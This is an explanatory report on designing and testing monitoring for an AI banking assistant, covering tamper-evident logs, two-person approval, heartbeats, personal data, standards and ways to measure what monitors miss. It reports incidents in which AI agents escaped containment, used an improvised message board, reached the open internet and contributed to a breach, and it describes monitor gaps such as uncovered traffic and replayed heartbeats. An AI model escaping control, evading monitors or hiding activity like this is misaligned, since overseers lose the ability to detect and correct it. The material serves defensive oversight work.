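The assistant's engineers shouldn't control the logs either, even if they are honest. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is the US government's catalogue of security controls, and its control AU-9 covers the protection of logs. NIST explains, in text reproduced in *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, that people with special access who are themselves being audited may obstruct the audit or alter its records. At the bank, an engineer whose update caused a hundred forbidden refunds would have a motive to do both.

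| Who | Logs | Threshold and other settings |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | No access | No access |
| The collecting program | Can add records | No access |
| The assistant's engineers | Can read redacted records | Can propose changes |
| The monitoring team | Can read full records when a case requires it | Can make changes after a second person approves |
| Log administrators | Can delete expired records after a second person approves | No access |

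These divisions work only if each person and program has separate credentials, such as passwords or cryptographic keys. If the assistant's server and the log server share a key, anyone who steals it controls both. The Australian guidance recommends a distinct identity for every agent and temporary credentials for its most powerful actions. The bank should also check whether any single account can override all the others. A cloud administrator who can delete the assistant's servers can often delete the log servers too, so the bank should keep the logs in a separate cloud account that another department runs.

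No single employee should be able to take certain actions without a second person's approval. The NIST control, reproduced in *Dual Authorization* by the security company Tenable, requires two authorised people to approve moving or deleting logs before the system does so. The Australian guidance recommends that the system hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The bank already requires a second person's approval to change a threshold, and it can extend this rule to changes to detector code and the calibration set.

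The second approver helps only if they check the request. If the same two colleagues approve each other's changes all day, they will probably stop reading them. Emergency stops shouldn't require a second approver.

Every change to a setting should have its own record of the old and new values, the reason, the time and the names of both people. Suppose a refund with a signal of 0.82 went through without an alarm. The monitor failed if the threshold was 0.70 that day, but it worked as configured if someone had raised the threshold to 0.90, in which case the investigator needs to ask who approved the change. These records belong in the tamper-evident log, because a person who makes an improper change may want to hide it.

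### When the monitor goes silent

The bank can notice that the monitor has failed from the lack of alarms, but this takes about ten minutes and works poorly at quiet times. A heartbeat is faster. The monitor sends a short message at fixed intervals to a second program, the watcher, which alerts staff if the messages stop.

Suppose the monitor sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, and the network loses one in a thousand. If the watcher raised an alarm after one missing heartbeat, there would be about three false alarms a day. If it waited for two missing in a row, there would be about one a year, assuming losses are independent. Real losses tend to cluster, so the bank would see more. With the two-heartbeat rule, a true failure would go unnoticed for at most a minute, during which the assistant would give about 700 unchecked responses.

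A heartbeat shows only that the part of the monitor sending it is running. The detector could keep sending heartbeats after the collecting program has crashed and conversations have stopped arriving. Each heartbeat should therefore include the number and time of the last record the detector scored, so that the watcher can compare that number with the number of replies the app has delivered. The monitor should also sign each heartbeat and give it a new number, so that nobody can stop the monitor and replay old heartbeats in its place.

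The watcher has to run on a different server from the monitor, with a different power supply and network connection, or one fault could stop both. The watcher can fail too, so the monitor should raise an alarm if the watcher stops acknowledging its heartbeats. If both fail together, employees have to notice that their screens have stopped updating.

An alert also has to reach someone. If the monitor posts alerts in the bank's internal chat and the chat service fails, the refund with the signal of 0.82 stays on hold and no employee knows about it. For severe alerts, the bank needs a second route, such as an automated phone call through another supplier. The system should use this route if nobody acknowledges the first message within, say, five minutes.

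If each alert route fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail together only once in 10,000 alerts. The second route adds much less protection if both depend on the same login service or internet connection. The bank should also keep alerts out of any channel where the assistant can post or respond, because the assistant could otherwise acknowledge an alert about itself.

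### Personal data in the logs

Customers tell a bank's assistant about debts, divorces and illnesses. If the monitor stores every conversation, its log may become the bank's most revealing data. People at NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep a system transparent without invading its users' privacy. Tamkin and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The more detail a log contains, the more faults it can reveal and the more harm a leak can do. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still help identify a customer.

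The simplest remedy is to keep less data for less time, but investigators may need old records. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its logging guidance that an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and that default retention periods are often too short. At 100,000 conversations a day, keeping the full text for 18 months means storing about 54 million conversations.

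The bank could instead keep all text for 30 days and then delete most of it. It would keep the full text for 18 months only for conversations with a refund (5,000 a day), a confirmed alarm (at most 900 a day) or a place in a 1 per cent random sample (1,000 a day). For the rest, it would keep the signal, the threshold and the version numbers. The bank would then hold the full text of at most 6.5 million conversations, about an eighth of the total. But if someone discovers a new kind of wrong answer after a year, the bank can study it only in the conversations it kept. Where the EU AI Act's duty to keep logs applies, its six-month minimum limits how much the bank can delete.

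A tamper-evident log should reveal any missing record, but the bank can still delete text if it stores the text separately and puts only its hash in the tree. When it deletes the text, the hash remains and the tree still matches its published root. However, someone could recover a short text, such as an account number, by hashing every possibility until one matches. To prevent this, the bank should attach a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

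Redaction removes sensitive details before logs are stored. Software can use a secret key to replace each account number with a code that is always the same for that account. An investigator can then see that a reply mentioned somebody else's account without learning whose it was. Free text is harder to redact. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations which found that software for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive content in sexually explicit stories. A program that removes card numbers could leave in a sentence about a customer's cancer treatment. The detector should score the full text before the software redacts it, because the removed details might be what makes a reply unsafe.

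With aggregated analysis, people see totals and summaries instead of conversations. The bank might report that 400 customers misunderstood a new fee this week, and leave out any topic with fewer than 50 customers. This is enough to follow a trend, but it would not reveal that the assistant had shown one customer another customer's account, so the bank still needs individual records for severe failures.

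The bank should log each time an employee opens a full record. If an employee opens 400 conversations in an evening without a case that requires it, the bank should find out why.

### What the standards require

The standards differ in how firmly they require these measures. NIST's SP 800-53, updated in August 2025, is voluntary for a private bank. The basic text of its control AU-9, quoted in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen people when it detects any of these. NIST includes this control in its sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, which it ranks by how much harm a security failure would do. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists further measures that NIST adds to AU-9.

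| Addition to AU-9 | Systems for which NIST selects it |
|---|---|
| Write logs to hardware that can't be overwritten | None by default |
| Store logs on a physically different system | High-impact |
| Protect logs and logging tools with cryptography | High-impact |
| Let only some administrators manage logging | Moderate- and high-impact |
| Require two people to approve moving or deleting logs | None by default |

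An organisation can therefore meet NIST's default requirements for even its most important systems without two-person approval. Some organisations add this requirement anyway, including the U.S. Department of Education in its *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025). The bank should do the same, since the measure costs little and makes it harder for one insider to erase the evidence.

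ETSI, a European standards body, wrote its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) specifically for AI. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard requires operators to log the actions of the system and its users, give the AI system only the permissions it needs, and tell users how the operator stores their data and who may review it. It recommends, but does not require, that operators analyse the logs and that developers keep a log of changes to prompts and other settings. A bank could therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. The standard also has no provision specifically on making logs tamper-evident, so the bank would need to take that from SP 800-53 or the Australian logging guidance.

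The 2026 guidance on agents is advisory, but it goes furthest in separating an agent from its logs. It also recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. An assistant that reads customers' accounts and pays refunds hardly fits that description, so a bank that follows the advice strictly would leave refunds to its employees, at least for now.

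## Testing whether the monitoring works

Suppose the bank's detector for leaked account data has raised no alarm for a month. Either the assistant leaked nothing, or the detector missed every leak. If there were three leaks and the detector catches 90 per cent of leaks, the chance that it misses all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If it catches only 10 per cent, the chance is 73 per cent, and if an engineer forgot to connect it, it is certain to miss them all. A month without alarms is therefore reassuring only if the bank has separate evidence that the detector works.

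Fortune reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers whose test led to the Hugging Face breach. The company's misalignment monitors did not cover that test, so the lack of alerts was not evidence of good behaviour.

### Coverage accounting

The easiest test is to compare total traffic with the traffic that the monitor checked. If the app delivers a million responses in a day and the monitor scores 980,000, coverage is 98 per cent. But the missing 20,000 might be every response from a voice feature that the bank launched last week, in which case the monitor covers none of that feature. The bank should therefore measure coverage separately for each feature, tool and version of the model.

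The total has to come from a source outside the monitor, such as the app's delivery records. If the bank rents its model, the supplier's bill is a useful second source because it includes every token, including any used by a forgotten trial version that neither the app nor the monitor counts.

A monitor can only catch failures in the traffic it covers. If unsafe responses are equally common everywhere, a monitor that covers 98 per cent of traffic and detects 90 per cent of the unsafe responses in it catches about 88 per cent of all unsafe responses. If half of the unsafe responses come from a voice feature that the monitor doesn't cover, it catches only 45 per cent.

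CNA reports an outside estimate of 75 to 94 per cent for OpenAI. This counts traffic that was eligible for monitoring, so it is an upper limit on what the monitor checked. If the monitor missed about 10 per cent of eligible traffic, as it may have with Codex, it checked between 68 and 85 per cent. A bank with complete logs should be able to calculate a single figure instead of a range.

### Seeded cases

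A seeded case is a known violation that the bank puts through the live system to check whether an alarm follows, so that it doesn't have to wait for the assistant to misbehave. An employee writes a conversation between the assistant and an invented customer that ends in a forbidden refund. A program then inserts the reply and the tool call where they would normally leave the assistant. The case then passes through the same collecting program, detector and threshold as real traffic. The payment software recognises the test account and blocks the payment, but only after the monitor has made its decision.

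If the monitor misses a share m of such cases, the chance that it catches all n of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

If the monitor's miss rate is 1 per cent, the chance that it catches all 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. If it does catch all 300, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. (The same arithmetic gives the minimum size of a calibration set.) A single miss raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the bank would then need 473 cases with only one miss to bring it back below 1 per cent. The bank's own detector should miss about 30 of the 300. Catching 270 would put its detection rate between roughly 86 and 93 per cent.

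These figures apply only to violations like the seeded ones. If employees write 300 versions of the story about a promise from the branch, the test provides little evidence of how often the monitoring misses wrong interest rates. Dividing the 300 evenly among five kinds of violation leaves 60 of each, which is enough to show a miss rate below 5 per cent for each kind, but not below 1 per cent. Near-copies also provide less evidence than separate cases. Gao treats versions of the same underlying case as one unit and keeps them from appearing in both training and testing. If the bank trains its classifier on last year's seeded cases and then reuses them for testing, the result will mostly measure how well the classifier has memorised them.

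Good seeded test cases come from people outside the detector's team, and from failures that customers reported after the monitor missed them. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, according to Diario TI.

Some seeded cases should run until an employee has acted on them. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026 that the company traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI would have passed a test in June that ended at the alert. The bank's reviewers shouldn't know which cases are seeded, and the bank should record how many they confirm and how long they take. It also has to remove these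 cases from its control charts, calibration set and training data.

### Auditing unflagged responses

Seeded cases test only for kinds of failure that someone has thought of. To find other kinds, people have to read a random sample of the responses that raised no alarm. Random review also deters attackers, but its purpose here is to estimate how much the monitor misses.

At a threshold of 0.70, the monitor passes 989,110 responses a day. If it catches 900 of the day's 1,000 unsafe responses, it passes the other 100, so about one in 9,900 passed responses is unsafe. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the number of passed responses that employees must read is roughly three divided by the share that is unsafe.

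| Unsafe responses missed each day | Share of unflagged responses | Responses to read | Hours, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 9,900 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 99,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |

A thousand hours would occupy two employees full time for a quarter, and they might find only a single case.

The bank can find more of the missed unsafe responses by reading more of those that scored just below the threshold. In this invented example, 40,030 responses scored between 0.50 and the threshold of 0.70, and 70 of them, or one in 572, were unsafe. Employees therefore need to read only about 1,700 of them for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unsafe response. The other 30 missed cases are among the 949,080 responses that scored below 0.50.

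Suppose employees spend 267 hours reading 4,000 responses from each group, and find seven unsafe ones in the higher-scoring group and none in the lower-scoring one. The estimate for the first group is 40,030 × 7/4,000, or 70 a day. The best estimate for the second group is zero, but the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,340, or 710 a day, and a sample of 4,000 could still contain none. Even if the figure of 70 is exact, the monitor could be missing anywhere from 70 to 780 unsafe responses a day, which would put its detection rate anywhere from 93 per cent down to 54 per cent.

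The bank could have a reviewer model read a much larger sample first, as OpenAI does with a random 5 per cent of the traffic that its probes don't flag. The larger sample narrows the range for failures the reviewer can recognise. Employees must still read some responses that both the detector and the reviewer passed, since the two may share a weakness. Employees also make mistakes, so the bank should mix known violations into their reading. If they recognise 80 per cent of these, it should divide the number of failures they find by 0.8.

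### Replaying recorded incidents

In a replay, engineers run the records of a past incident through the current monitor and note when it would have raised an alarm. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. According to The Tribune, OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the activity before the models reached external services.

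The main weakness is that OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident. Its engineers knew what the agents had done, so they may have built a monitor that detects this incident but would miss the next one. Even if they hadn't known, one success would be weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only 5 per cent of incidents could also have caught this one.

A replay also includes only recorded activity. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) notes that its data did not capture some of the communication and activity related to the attack. If a monitor would have detected the missing activity first, the replay shows the alarm coming later than it would have. The replay may also show the alarm coming too early if it includes records that investigators collected only afterward, since the live monitor wouldn't have had them.

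A replay also does not test whether people would have responded. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, so it seems optimistic to assume that an alert at 30 minutes would have stopped the agents.

The September incident is better evidence about detection, because nobody could have tuned the monitor to it in advance. According to Business Today, the live system flagged that agent within 15 minutes.

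The bank can make its own replays more convincing by keeping some incidents away from the engineers who tune the detector. If it had 12 incidents last year, the engineers could tune the detector on the first eight and someone else could test it on the last four. The bank should also replay ordinary traffic from the same days and count the false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every incident.

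### Safety gained and availability lost

These tests mostly measure whether the monitor catches failures. To judge whether the whole system is better with the monitor than without it, the bank also has to count what the monitor wrongly blocks. Dario and colleagues use three measures, each as a share of all cases:

- **Safety gain:** the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
- **Residual hazard:** the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
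- **Availability cost:** the model is right and the monitor rejects its output.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. At a threshold of 0.70, the bank's safety gain is 0.09 per cent, its residual hazard is 0.01 per cent and its availability cost is about 1 per cent.

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a small neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They tested it on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. The network missed the runway or marked it in the wrong place in 20.2 per cent of the images.

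They added three monitors. A domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range set for landing. An input monitor rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges. A box monitor, like the one Henzinger and colleagues designed, checked values inside the network. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
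|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stopped nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement one another. But they did so by rejecting 41 per cent of all images, including 39 per cent of those the network got right. Their safety gain was 0.097, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have given 0.082. When the system accepted an image, the result was almost as likely to be wrong as it was without the monitors. By comparison, the bank's detector stops 900 of the 1,000 unsafe responses, whereas rejecting the same share of all responses at random, 1.089 per cent, would stop about 11.

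A second experiment used images that the researchers had blurred, brightened, fogged or covered with noise. With heavy noise, the network failed on 81.6 per cent of images, and the input monitor left no residual hazard because it rejected every image. With light noise, the network failed on 31.9 per cent, but the monitor still rejected 99.8 per cent. The researchers consider such caution acceptable because these conditions are rare. The input monitor was much less effective against one kind of blur. At medium strength, this blur caused the network to fail on 38.6 per cent of all images, and the monitor stopped errors on 6 per cent of all images.

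Dario and colleagues judge that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose a small network and a simple input monitor, so better components might do much better. They also assessed each image separately, while a real landing produces a series of images, and losing one may not matter. The lesson for the bank is to report all three measures together, because reporting only that the monitors halved the hazard would leave out the low availability.

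### When to test again

Gao argues that a test result depends on the conditions of the test, including what the monitor predicts, what it can read, when it reads it, what counts as one alarm unit and which cases set the threshold. If any of these changes, the operator needs new evidence or a good reason to think the old result still applies. Gao also sorts claims about activation monitors into three levels. The lowest is that a probe ranks new cases well, the next is that it improves on a good text detector, and the highest is that its alarms work at a fixed threshold, with enough cases to prove it. None of the monitors in Gao's four test settings reached the highest level.

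| Change | What may go wrong | What the bank should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Probes and thresholds no longer fit, and the reasoning reveals less | All the tests |
| New prompt | Different wording shifts the scores | False-alarm check and a small set of seeded cases |
| New tool | The assistant can act in ways that no check covers | Coverage accounting and seeded cases for that tool |
| New user group | Unfamiliar requests cause misses or false alarms | Calibration and an audit of that group's unflagged responses |
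| New detector, threshold or reviewer instructions | The monitor misses failures that it used to catch | Seeded cases, replays and the false-alarm check |

A new model needs the fullest retest, even if it comes from the same supplier and does better on every other measure. The Stack notes that written reasoning is less useful to a monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models. If a bank switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and kept a reviewer that relied on written reasoning, the reviewer might miss more failures even though nobody had changed it.

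Sixty seeded cases are enough to test most edits to the prompt, because catching all of them shows that the miss rate is below 5 per cent for that kind of case. If every edit required the full set of 300, employees would start calling their edits trivial to avoid the test. The bank should still run the full set at least once a quarter, even if it has changed nothing, because its customers may have changed without the bank noticing.

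### What an outside assessor needs

The people who test the monitor usually work for the organisation that wants it to pass. An outside assessor can correct for this, but not if the bank chooses what the assessor reads. The assessor needs traffic totals recorded separately from the monitor, the history of thresholds and model versions, and the times when people responded to alerts. The assessor also needs to draw their own random sample of unflagged responses and put their own seeded cases through the live system without warning the reviewers. Private conversations with employees matter too, because logs rarely record why somebody ignored an alert.

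Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need expertise in how tests of advanced models go wrong, and that they shouldn't hold equity in the company.

AI companies began to grant this kind of access in 2026. In the pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The researchers did not verify that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities. METR's notice at first repeated OpenAI's statement that it had fixed all of them, but METR corrected this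 on 29 October. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now says that it has fixed most of them and that one repair is unfinished.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes further. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was withheld. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, so it can't audit a sample of customers' unflagged conversations. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish.

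OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed, so its review is in effect an audit of unflagged outputs. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another assessment of the monitors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

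The terms for Apollo support that criticism. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

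One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. A lack of alerts can't establish this, just as a month without alerts can't show that the bank's assistant leaked nothing. So Apollo will also examine whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.
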